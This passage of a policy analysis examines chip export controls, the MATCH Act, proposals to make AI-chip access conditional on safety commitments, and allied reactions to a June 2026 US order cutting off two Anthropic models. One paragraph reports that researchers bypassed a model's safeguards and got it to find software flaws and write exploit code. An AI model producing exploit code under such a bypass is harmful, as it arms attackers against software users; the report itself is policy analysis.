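But a threat explains when these governments acted better than why they were willing to, because they have not acted only when forced. The Dutch withheld EUV machines in 2019, after Commerce had found that it could not block the sale under its own rules. In 2023 both allies adopted controls on technologies in which their firms led the market, but refused to copy the American rules in full. In November 2026 all 27 EU governments extended controls on EUV-related and other chip equipment across the Union, after accepting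 the commitments themselves.

The common deadline is also too short for allied governments. After the three governments reached their understanding in January 2023, Japan took 177 days to put its rules into force and the Netherlands took 217. Both would have missed the MATCH Act's 150-day limit even though they did what they had agreed to do. The extension to 240 days would have covered them, but only if four American cabinet departments had agreed to grant it. An ally that also had to negotiate the content of its controls would have little chance of meeting the deadline.

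The 2019 decision on EUV is the clearest case so far of voluntary joining. The 2023 measures also qualify, with some doubt. The allies chose the scope, their firms lost little, and they shared at least part of Washington's concern about military uses, but the allies also knew that the United States could extend its own rules. The 2024 licence exception relied on a mild penalty with a defensible purpose. The December 2024 exemption relied on a threat that never took effect for Japan and the Netherlands. The MATCH Act relies almost entirely on threat, because an ally that matches US controls would lose the sales and gain only the right to refuse the licences itself.

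Coerced matching is also harder to keep up. Washington can see whether an ally has passed a law, but much of its effect depends on how carefully the ally's officials check buyers, investigate front companies and share what they find. In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly accused ASML of letting one of its most advanced machines reach China, which the company denied. Settling such a dispute requires help from Dutch customs and investigators, and a government that resents the rule will probably be less willing to help.

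### Where the bill stands

The House passed its version of the annual defence bill on 22 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). The MATCH Act's prospects improved in November after allegations about Chinese espionage involving Nvidia, which did not concern Dutch or Japanese machines. The Act's prospects improved again when Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures.

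The outlook was less certain by 8 December, when IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considered the bill too broad and thought it might be left out of the defence legislation. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week for two days of talks. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. Congress had not yet voted on the final text.

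A delay would help the Netherlands. If the MATCH Act has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The Dutch would then have another chance to ask for a longer deadline, case-by-case servicing licences, or an incentive named in the bill itself. Gallego still expects enough support in Congress to keep restricting exports of advanced chip technology to China.

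## Access to chips as the reward for joining

The MATCH Act would get allies to cooperate by making refusal expensive. Many researchers would rather offer states something they want, and the usual candidate is access to advanced AI chips. The argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI chips are very valuable to a state, and nothing else does the same job.
2. Only a few countries can supply them.
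3. Those countries can refuse to sell to non-members, and would do so.
4. Access is worth more to a state than its obligations as a member would cost.

If all four are true, any state that wants chips will join, and the participation condition holds without trade or defence penalties. Members also have a reason to stay, because they will need newer chips within a few years. Nobody has to fund the reward, since members pay for the chips they buy.

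The size of the reward is the gap between what a member can get and what an outsider can get anyway. In the example of the five allies, each needed a reward worth more than 3. Suppose a member's access to chips is worth 8. An ally with no other source of computing power would lose all 8 by refusing, so it joins. But if it can get Chinese chips, rented chips and free models worth a total of 6, it loses only 2 by refusing, so it stays out.

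A state that joins to keep access to chips it could already buy freely is responding to a threat rather than an inducement, according to the earlier test.

### Proposals that make chips conditional

The best-known proposal of this kind is Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would hold frontier AI systems in their territory to common safety standards. They would also share the benefits of AI, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little, to compensate states for the cost of regulating. They would rely mainly on export controls on chips and cloud computing to keep non-members from undermining these two commitments.

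O'Keefe does not expect states to let an international body regulate their AI companies directly, so members would negotiate standards together and write them into their own laws. International inspectors and other members would check compliance. A state that broke the rules could lose its membership, and with it access to frontier hardware and software. The United States and its allies would form the core, but most states willing to accept the terms could join. He also expects allies to want procedures that restrain the most powerful members. Such procedures would matter a great deal to the Netherlands after its experience with American rules on chipmaking tools.

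Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement offers a simpler exchange. Only states with a certified system for regulating frontier AI could import large quantities of the most advanced chips. An International AI Agency would set the standards and check compliance, and a state that failed could regain access by correcting the problem. Belfield expects states to join because they fear unsafe AI and do not want a compute haven to undercut them. He adds that once the agreement exists, states will want to keep their access "whether they initially agreed with it or not", so those that disagreed would be joining under the threat of losing access.

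In August 2023 Robert Trager and eleven colleagues proposed a related scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, under which an international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies or AI projects, against minimum standards of oversight. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised hardware to them. American aviation regulators can similarly restrict airlines from countries whose safety oversight falls below international standards.

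Trager's import ban would still put pressure on outsiders that found other chips, because even a country with plenty of Huawei hardware would lose customers. But the ban would be very hard to enforce, because companies now use AI to design, make and sell so many products that customs officers would struggle to decide which ones to stop.

The obligations in these proposals affect states with frontier developers most. Kenya and Portugal have no frontier AI to regulate, so they would give up almost nothing by promising to regulate it, and even a modest reward would be enough to persuade them. The United States, as sponsor, has the most to regulate, and nobody can easily deny it chips that its own companies design. Conditional access therefore does little to make the United States keep its own promises.

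### What a state keeps when it leaves

A generous reward can help a state break the agreement later. O'Keefe warns that a recipient could defect and "still walk away with shared assets" such as chips and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. He concludes that benefits have to be valuable to the recipient without harming the other members if it defects.

If a state joins, buys 100,000 H100s and leaves two years later, the other members can refuse to sell it new chips. Belfield considers this a strong penalty because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. Newer generations soon overtake them, so a company that cannot keep buying falls behind. If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a cluster that was big enough for one when the state joined would be 25 times too small after two years.

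But the same chips become more useful as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Egan reports, then after two years the state's old cluster could train a model that would have taken eight times as much compute at the start. The state would fall far behind the frontier but could still build a more dangerous model than it could on the day it joined. Cutting off new chips would hurt it commercially without taking away the ability that worried the other members.

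The form of the benefit therefore matters as much as its size. O'Keefe suggests letting recipients choose among subsidised use of AI models, help adapting models to local needs, dedicated computing capacity, training for local staff, and cash.

| Benefit | What a state keeps after leaving | Risk to the other members |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Nothing | Low |
| Computing power in another member's data centre | Any models it trained there | Moderate |
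| Cash and training | All of it | Low, unless it buys chips elsewhere |
| Chips on its own soil | The chips | High |
| Model weights | The model, permanently | Very high |

The safest benefits for members to offer are those they can withdraw immediately. Recipients have the most reason to distrust these benefits, so they will value them less unless they have some guarantee of access.

### Chinese chips, open models and rented computing

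Huawei is the main alternative to American chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* judged in early 2025 that the company was at least one to two generations behind Nvidia. Jeffrey Kessler, then in charge of US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. On paper, a 910C has about three-quarters of the speed of an Nvidia H100, so that would equal roughly 450,000 H100s. Broadcom shipped more than four times as much computing power in TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

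Chinese companies want most of Huawei's output, so Huawei cannot replace Nvidia for a country planning an enormous data centre, but it could easily supply a government that wants a few thousand chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips, but her office soon withdrew the statement. Earlier that month, the US Commerce Department had warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules. So Washington can make Chinese chips less attractive as well as offering American ones.

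O'Keefe sees China's chip industry as a serious weakness in his plan. He thinks that if the industry succeeds, the agreement would have to admit China or become much less effective. In 2024, Belfield thought an independent Chinese supply chain was years or decades away. Huawei's growth since then makes the shorter end of that range more likely.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also reduce the value of membership. A state that mainly wants AI for translation or office work can run one on modest hardware, but serving millions of people still takes a great many chips. So open models weaken the reward most for countries with small ambitions, and may increase demand for chips in countries that want to offer AI to their whole population.

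Renting computing power was the easiest way around American controls until November 2026. In 2009 the Commerce Department decided that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally import.

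The November rule closes part of this gap by limiting how much computing power overseas data centres can provide to companies from China and other embargoed countries without a licence. It places no such limit on other customers, so if Indonesia declined to join a chip agreement, its companies could still rent large amounts of American computing power. To exclude them, members would have to check the nationality and owners of every large cloud customer, which would add to the burden of joining for any country with a cloud industry.

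Renting computing power is a weaker substitute for owning chips when a government wants that power under its own control. A defence ministry, for example, will care where its chips are, even though a bank in Jakarta may not.

### What refusing a sale costs

Members also have to be willing to turn customers away. If a chipmaker refuses an order for 50,000 H100s, worth about $1.25 billion, it loses almost nothing as long as other buyers are waiting for the same chips. Refusing a sale currently costs chipmakers unusually little because shortages of memory and packaging have kept chips scarce. Once supply catches up, each refusal will mean a lost sale, and part of the loss will fall on TSMC and the South Korean memory makers. Their governments would then be accepting losses to domestic companies to enforce a penalty that Washington may have chosen.

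Companies that expect to lose sales also lobby. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, more than the US diffusion rule of January 2025 would probably have allowed, according to CSIS. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, wrote three blog posts against the rule in under two months.

The American government has wavered too. In December 2025 it agreed to let China buy Nvidia's second most advanced AI chips, although security conditions then held up the shipments. If China, the main target of the controls, can buy good chips without joining anything, other states have less reason to accept obligations in exchange for theirs.

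A threat to withhold chips would be even weaker against the allies that help make them. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that if Washington restricted chip sales to close allies, Japan and the Netherlands might refuse further limits on chipmaking tools, or even relax the ones they had. The United States would then lose Dutch cooperation on lithography, which protects the US lead, while trying to gain Dutch cooperation on something else.

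### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule came closest to putting the argument into practice. It sorted the world into three groups.

| Group | Members | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost none |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027 |
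| Embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran and others | No sales |

A government in the middle group could double its cap to about 100,000 by signing an agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents per company a year did not count toward the cap. Companies based in the middle group could also apply for a special status that would let each hold up to 320,000 by the end of 2027, if they met strict security standards and reduced their dependence on Chinese suppliers.

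The reward for signing was permission to buy 50,000 more chips at the market price, which was worth nothing to a country that wanted only 20,000. According to the Carnegie analysis, the basic cap would cover much of the commercial demand in most countries, since most data centres have far fewer than 50,000 of these chips, but India would probably reach it quickly. So the offer could influence only the few middle-group countries with large ambitions, such as India, Malaysia and the Gulf states.

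Even for them, the rule withheld the best reward. According to CSIS, one aim was to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier. The rule also set out no way for a country to move into the top group, which the Carnegie analysis described as a mistake. American officials, like O'Keefe, feared that a recipient might misuse or pass on what it received, so they made the reward smaller, which gave governments less reason to sign.

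Many partners saw the rule as a demotion. India and Israel complained about their exclusion from the top group. The group also left out 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly supported American security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine. The European Commission expressed concern and said the whole EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. CSIS predicted that some middle-group countries might work together to build a less advanced AI industry of their own, reducing their dependence on Washington without siding with Beijing.

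The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control the chokepoints. The rule gave them nearly unlimited access to chips without requiring them to sign anything, so it gave them no reason to accept a registry or tighter controls.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. One reason it gave, as quoted by the research firm Kharon, was that the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The rule therefore shows how governments react to a cap on their chip access, but not how many would have signed an agreement to raise it.

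Commerce took another 18 months to repeal most of the rule. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* that the rule was still legally in effect, though unenforced.

### The Gulf agreements

President Trump visited the Gulf in the same week that the Commerce Department dropped the diffusion rule, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) negotiated directly for chips. Both had needed American licences for advanced chips since 2023. Unlike Poland or India, they were offered more access to chips than they already had.

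An earlier deal had already shown that a buyer would accept restrictions and oversight. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the leading Emirati AI company. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes the binding agreement behind the investment, which the two companies made with input from the U.S. and Emirati governments. G42 promised to screen out Chinese customers, protect the technology from diversion and accept oversight by a joint committee. Microsoft could seek financial penalties for breaches through arbitration in London. Although the agreement did not require it, G42 also removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in several Chinese technology companies.

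The preliminary US–UAE deal of May 2025 was far larger. It reportedly allowed up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year, with about 100,000 for G42 and the rest for American companies operating in the UAE. Using CSIS's conversions, G42's share alone would be 230,000 to 380,000 H100-equivalents a year. Under the diffusion rule, the UAE's national cap through 2027 would have been about 100,000 H100-equivalents even if it had signed an agreement, although approved companies could have held more.

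In return, Chavez expected licences to ban Chinese technology and personnel, and to require activity logs, audits and American inspection rights. These obligations are similar to those a chip registry would impose. They are the best evidence so far that a government will accept inspections for chips, although the UAE is an unusually rich buyer that makes none of the supply chain's key parts. When Chavez wrote in October 2025, the terms were unsettled and Washington had not yet approved exports for the main campus. The following month Commerce authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for G42 and the same number for the Saudi company Humain.

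Having American firms run most of the chips also addresses part of O'Keefe's worry. If the UAE broke the agreement, the companies could stop providing services and withhold their models, but the hardware would still be there.

The two Gulf states offered to distance themselves from China and agreed to invest in the United States, but they did not have to adopt safety rules for frontier AI. An agreement meant to make AI safer would need other commitments, and each one added would offset some of the reward for joining. Separate deals are also slow. According to the Carnegie analysis, the Biden administration took months to help arrange the Microsoft–G42 partnership, and American officials probably could not handle dozens of such negotiations at once.

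### From a global licence to an export programme

In early 2026 the Trump administration considered a rule that would make every buyer bargain for chips. Alper and Nellis of Reuters, who saw a draft, reported in March that it would cover allies too.

| Size of installation | What the draft would have required |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possibly a licence, unless the seller monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stops them from linking into a cluster |
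| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly visits by American export officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

The draft would have made access almost purely conditional, and close allies would have lost their free access. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought it could reduce smuggling and make very large clusters more secure, but he worried that the administration meant to use it "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". Freifeld reported that Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March, 15 days after the government's website listed it for review. An official said it had only ever been a draft.

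Within 14 months, two administrations wrote rules to make access to chips conditional across much of the world, and neither rule was enforced. This is strong evidence against the premise that suppliers will refuse chips to non-members. American officials have the legal power to withhold them, but companies want the sales, partners object, and White House policy changes.

Three days after withdrawing the draft, Commerce launched the American AI Exports Program, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The program, which stems from a July 2025 executive order, promotes sales of complete packages of American AI technology. By July 2026 it had received 78 applications, three times as many as officials expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November Commerce chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies. They will get priority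 in export reviews, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). The program's new name, American SI Exports, uses the administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

Faster reviews can be withheld from countries that don't join, and granting them takes little from anyone else. But they go to consortia of companies, so they give a foreign government no direct reason to accept inspections or safety rules. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway, and they want the administration to use it as a tool of foreign policy. Commerce could do that by reserving the fastest reviews for buyers in countries that keep a chip registry. The State Department started a separate programme in August to speed up trade in AI-related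 materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

### The rules in force in December 2026

Most close allies can again buy advanced AI chips without an American licence. The regulation that took effect on 19 November requires licences for sales to embargoed countries, to the groups of countries that needed them before the diffusion rule, and to the five countries that the Commerce Department considers diversion risks, including Singapore and Malaysia. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

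The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea therefore have nearly full access to chips without joining, so Washington would have to restrict that access before it could offer chips as a reward. Singapore and Malaysia have more to gain from an offer of licence-free access, though both had it until November.

The November regulation preserved the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster point out. The United States could therefore legally require licences again for chips made in Taiwan and sold to Germany or Japan, without the consent of any of the three.

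## Guarantees that access will not be cut off

An ally that joins a regime in return for chips has to trust the supplier to keep supplying them. It makes its concessions early, by opening its data centres to inspectors or giving up sales, but receives the benefits over many years. Once it depends on the chips, the supplier can cut them off or demand more concessions. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a promise but one has little reason to believe it because nothing stops the other from breaking it later.

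### How much risk an ally can accept

In the example of the five allies, a members-only reward of 3.5 made joining worth 4.5, against 4 for staying out. Now suppose there is a chance *p* that the sponsor withdraws the reward for good soon after an ally joins. The ally still gets 5 in security and still bears its cost of 4, so joining pays only if

1 + 3.5(1 − *p*) ≥ 4

which means that *p* can be at most one in seven, or about 14%. A reward of 6 would make joining worthwhile up to a risk of one in two. Dependence works the other way. If the ally's banks and hospitals have rebuilt their systems around the supply, and losing it costs them a further 1.5, the highest acceptable risk falls to one in ten.

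An ally that loses its reward can also leave, but leaving doesn't restore everything it gave up by joining. It can't take back secrets it has disclosed, and Chinese customers that have found other suppliers may not return. If leaving did restore everything, the ally would be back at 4, as if it had never joined, and it could safely try membership at any level of risk.

| Part of the cost of 4 that leaving does not recover | Highest risk at which joining still pays |
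|---|---|
| 0 | Any |
| 1 | 1 in 3 |
| 2 | 1 in 5 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 in 7 |

A regime can therefore reduce the problem without any promise from the supplier, by leaving the obligations that are hardest to reverse until last. An ally can stop inspections the day a supplier breaks its word, but it can't take back a full list of its chips once it has shared one.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the United States cut off its allies' access to two AI models. The case shows how quickly a supplier can act, although it did not involve chips.

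On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending software against attack. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

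Lutnick relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using them to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide. The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to the department's long-standing advice on cloud services. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein still considered the legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

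The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. The company stood to benefit from that finding, but the government has published no evidence against it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

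On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic restored it to some American organisations that run critical infrastructure. On 30 June, 18 days after the controls began, he wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but when the controls ended Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington over its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5. In return, the company had built a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it promised American evaluators earlier access to its models but made no equivalent promise to allied governments.

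### What allies concluded

The Dutch government gave the most detailed allied account of the shutdown in *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* (Aerdts, 2026), the answers that the state secretary for economic affairs gave parliament on 31 August. Two MPs had asked whether Dutch and European users had lost access purely because of an American decision, with no European say or right of appeal. Aerdts answered yes, and added that every user had lost access. She also said that the US government had not warned the Dutch government and that no European model was comparable to Fable or Mythos.

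Aerdts nonetheless judged the direct effect of an export ban on one model to be small, because good alternatives remained on sale and open models were coming close to the best closed ones. The five-ally numbers support this judgment. If an ally receives its reward evenly through the year, losing 18 days reduces the reward of 3.5 by about 0.17, leaving it above the 3 the ally needs. The ban does more damage by raising the ally's estimate of the risk. A government that had put the chance of a permanent cut-off at 5% might now put it at 20%, and on these numbers it would no longer join.

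She wrote that building foreign models into Dutch systems increases dependence, and she advised restraint in relying on a non-European supplier's model to find software flaws. She wanted Europe to build its own capacity, and until then she wanted to secure access together with EU partners and like-minded "middle powers". The cabinet would discuss its preparations for another cut-off with parliament only in confidence.

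Four days after the order, the Dutch MPs Klos and Dassen proposed in *Motie van de leden Klos en Dassen* (2026) that parliament declare that the availability of AI must not depend on unilateral decisions by third countries. A European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The order had also cut off the EU's own cybersecurity agency, and Brussels had to negotiate with the White House rather than with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

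G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune that the six members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset". The leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, but the summit ended with only a pledge of closer coordination, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that the partners could be countries or companies. The distinction matters to allies because their governments would gain no right to access if Washington approved companies one by one.

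The US government was responding to a security concern about Anthropic, an American company it was already in a dispute with, since the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March. Nobody accused the Netherlands or any other ally of wrongdoing. An ally can lower the risk of a penalty by keeping its promises, but it can do very little about disputes like this one.

### Why a supplier wants to keep its discretion

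The obvious reason to cut off access without notice is speed. If a technique really did turn a public model into a hacking tool, a month's notice would give attackers that long to use it. Kessler told Congress that letters of this type do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as licence applications do. Giving written reasons can also do harm by showing other attackers where to look. Notice of a chip cutoff would let a buyer who plans to resell chips to China stock up first.

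Discretion also gives the government leverage over its own companies. A presidential order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which developers show the government new models before release. Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't take part.

A chip regime adds a third reason, which is harder to dismiss. Members keep their promises partly because they could lose their access. A supplier that guaranteed access unconditionally could not punish a member for smuggling chips or expelling inspectors by cutting it off. An ally needs a guarantee that it can be cut off only for its own breach, and someone other than the supplier to decide whether a breach has happened.

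The American government recognises the problem when it is the customer. Under a presidential memorandum on national security, no vendor should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that Washington has now made Anthropic cut off allied governments in this way.

Suppliers also lose by keeping the option to cut off access. Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, and American export controls can't restrict access to them.

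### Notice, reasons and appeal

A treaty could forbid a supplier to cut off a member without notice, written reasons and a right of appeal. With thirty days' notice, users would probably not have lost access in June, because Anthropic and the government settled the matter in 18 days. But no government would sign such a rule without an exception for emergencies, and Lutnick would surely have used it.

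The emergency procedure is therefore the part worth negotiating. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, proposes one in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). A new agency would check a specific claim within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. Courts could review the order, and it would lapse unless the agency published written findings within 30 days. The remedy would match the danger, so a narrow way around a model's safeguards might lead only to a patch and closer monitoring.

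Matching the remedy to the danger would have helped a great deal in June, because Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running while it built the filter that eventually satisfied the government. The deadline for written findings would not have helped, since the affair ended 12 days before they would have been due. Rasser also wants allies to recognise the agency's reviews, and argues that a predictable process would bring back some allies that are now looking for other suppliers. But his process is entirely American, and an ally would want its own right to challenge an order instead of having to ask the White House, as Brussels did.

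Any guarantee also has to be limited to users whom the supplier can identify. Even if the June order had exempted all NATO citizens, Anthropic could not have told a Dutch user from a Chinese one, and would probably have switched off the models anyway. But it was able to restore Mythos 5 to named organisations within days of the 26 June letter. Members could register their hospitals, banks and cyber-defence agencies in advance, so that an emergency order could leave those accounts open.

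American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, so allies may want the promise of access backed by money. Suppose an ally puts the risk of a cut-off at one in four. The reward of 3.5 is then worth 2.625 on average, which is too little. Compensation of 1.5, payable whenever the supplier cuts off a member that has kept its promises, raises the average to 3, which is enough. The supplier could deposit the money with a third party, to be released by arbitrators. Microsoft already has a similar right to arbitration against the Emirati company G42, and an ally could reasonably ask for the same right against its supplier.

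### Decisions by several governments

Members could also require several governments to agree before anyone cuts off a member. If Washington would want a cut-off in 20% of cases and the other governments would support half of those cut-offs, an ally's risk of losing access falls from 20% to 10%, below the limit of one in seven (about 14%).

The United States is very unlikely to let foreign governments decide what an American company may sell. It might accept a narrower rule that let it act alone for 72 hours, after which it would need other members' consent to keep the order in force against them. In June, the 72 hours would have run out on the first day of the Evian summit. The British government's AI institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so at least one ally could have judged the evidence for itself. Given how the other six leaders felt, they would probably have refused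 to extend the order, or extended it only for the short time needed to build the filter.

Washington would object that allies have an interest in voting for access, whatever the danger. Members could reduce that bias by giving the decision to their testing institutes rather than their trade ministers.

### Computing on the ally's soil

In June, governments would have had no better access to AI models if the data centres they rely on had been inside their own borders, as many of them want. The order covered re-export and transfers within any foreign country, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to let Dutch users reach a copy of Fable 5 running in Amsterdam. A local operator that held its own copy could have defied the order, but would have risked losing all its other American suppliers.

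Hosting protects the supply of computing much better. A chip installed in the Netherlands keeps working if the US government refuses to sell another, unless the chip has a built-in remote shutdown. The owner could move its work to an open model the same week. This gives an ally years to adapt, compared with the 90 minutes Anthropic's customers had, though the protection weakens as the chips age.

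Foreign-owned equipment also gives the host some leverage. The economist Oliver Williamson described how trading partners can make promises believable by exchanging "hostages", assets that each would lose if it broke the deal. An American company with billions of dollars of chips in the Netherlands would lobby hard against any order that put them at risk. ASML gives the Netherlands more leverage, though neither side calls it a hostage. When the MPs asked Aerdts what the government was doing to develop more technologies that others depend on, like ASML's, she referred them to general competitiveness programmes.

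### A reserve like the nuclear fuel bank

Countries with nuclear power stations have faced this problem for decades, because few states enrich uranium and a supplier might refuse to sell for political reasons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, owns a reserve for such cases. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million for it if governments added $100 million. The IAEA's board approved the plan in 2010, and since 2019 the agency has held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough to fuel one large reactor for three years.

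A state can buy from the bank if political events have interrupted its supply and it cannot find fuel on the market. It must have accepted full IAEA inspections, and the agency must have found no diversion of nuclear material. The buyer pays the market price so that the IAEA can restock. The supplier that caused the interruption has no say in whether the state qualifies. These rules let the bank refuse states that were cut off for cheating and supply those cut off for other reasons. A chip regime could copy them, with its own audits in place of IAEA inspections.

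The fuel bank's physical reserve is harder to copy, because uranium keeps for decades while AI chips lose much of their value in a few years. If a member uses 100,000 H100s and needs a tenth of them for essential services, a reserve of 10,000 would cost about $300 million at $30,000 a chip. That is twice what donors gave for the fuel bank, and members would have to replace the chips regularly. They could recover part of the cost by renting the chips cheaply to customers who agree to give them up in an emergency. The United States would also have to license the whole reserve in advance, because its export rules would still apply to the chips abroad.

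In June a reserve would have added little for ordinary users, because Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors stayed available and organisations could switch to them. Organisations that had used Mythos 5 to find software flaws had the most to gain from a backup, but a supplier would be least willing to store a copy of that model abroad. Reserves therefore suit computing and older models better than the latest models.

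The fuel bank has not been tested in a crisis, and no country bought from it in its first five years. That may mean the market works, or that the bank discourages political cut-offs. Some developing countries were wary of it from the start because they feared it would be used as an argument against enriching their own uranium. Allies planning their own chip industries could worry about a chip reserve for the same reason.

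### Joint ownership

An ally that owns part of an AI project has a stronger claim to continued access than a customer does. Belfield proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would carry out frontier training runs together, at sites with extensive security controls. It would start with a pilot project, expand investment if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. He expects frontier training to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states, with cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. If he is right, most allies could own a frontier model only through a share in a joint project.

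Owning a share of the partnership would not by itself have protected allies' access in June. If the partnership's models ran in the United States, an order like Lutnick's would have locked out the allied owners and their engineers, just as it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The founding agreement would have to exempt members' citizens from such orders, and Congress would have to put the exemption into law.

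Nuclear fuel offers two precedents. In the 1970s Iran bought an indirect 10% share in Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, but relations collapsed after the 1979 revolution and Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. Urenco, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded under a 1970 treaty, has enrichment plants in all three countries, so none of them can cut off the other two. The equivalent for AI would be to keep a complete copy of each model in several member states.

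That arrangement also spreads secrets. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs from the Urenco project to Pakistan, which used them to build nuclear weapons. American officials would have good reason to fear similar theft of model weights, which are far easier to copy than a centrifuge.

### Building at home

The Dutch government's main answer to the June cut-off was to build more capacity in Europe. It pointed to shared European computing centres, including one in Groningen, and to a Franco-German project with the European Commission to develop frontier models, in which it had expressed conditional interest. But in March the cabinet had said it had no room in its budget to join the EU's planned €20 billion fund for up to five very large AI data centres. After June, MPs asked it to reconsider, and Aerdts replied that private companies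 should finance such centres in full.

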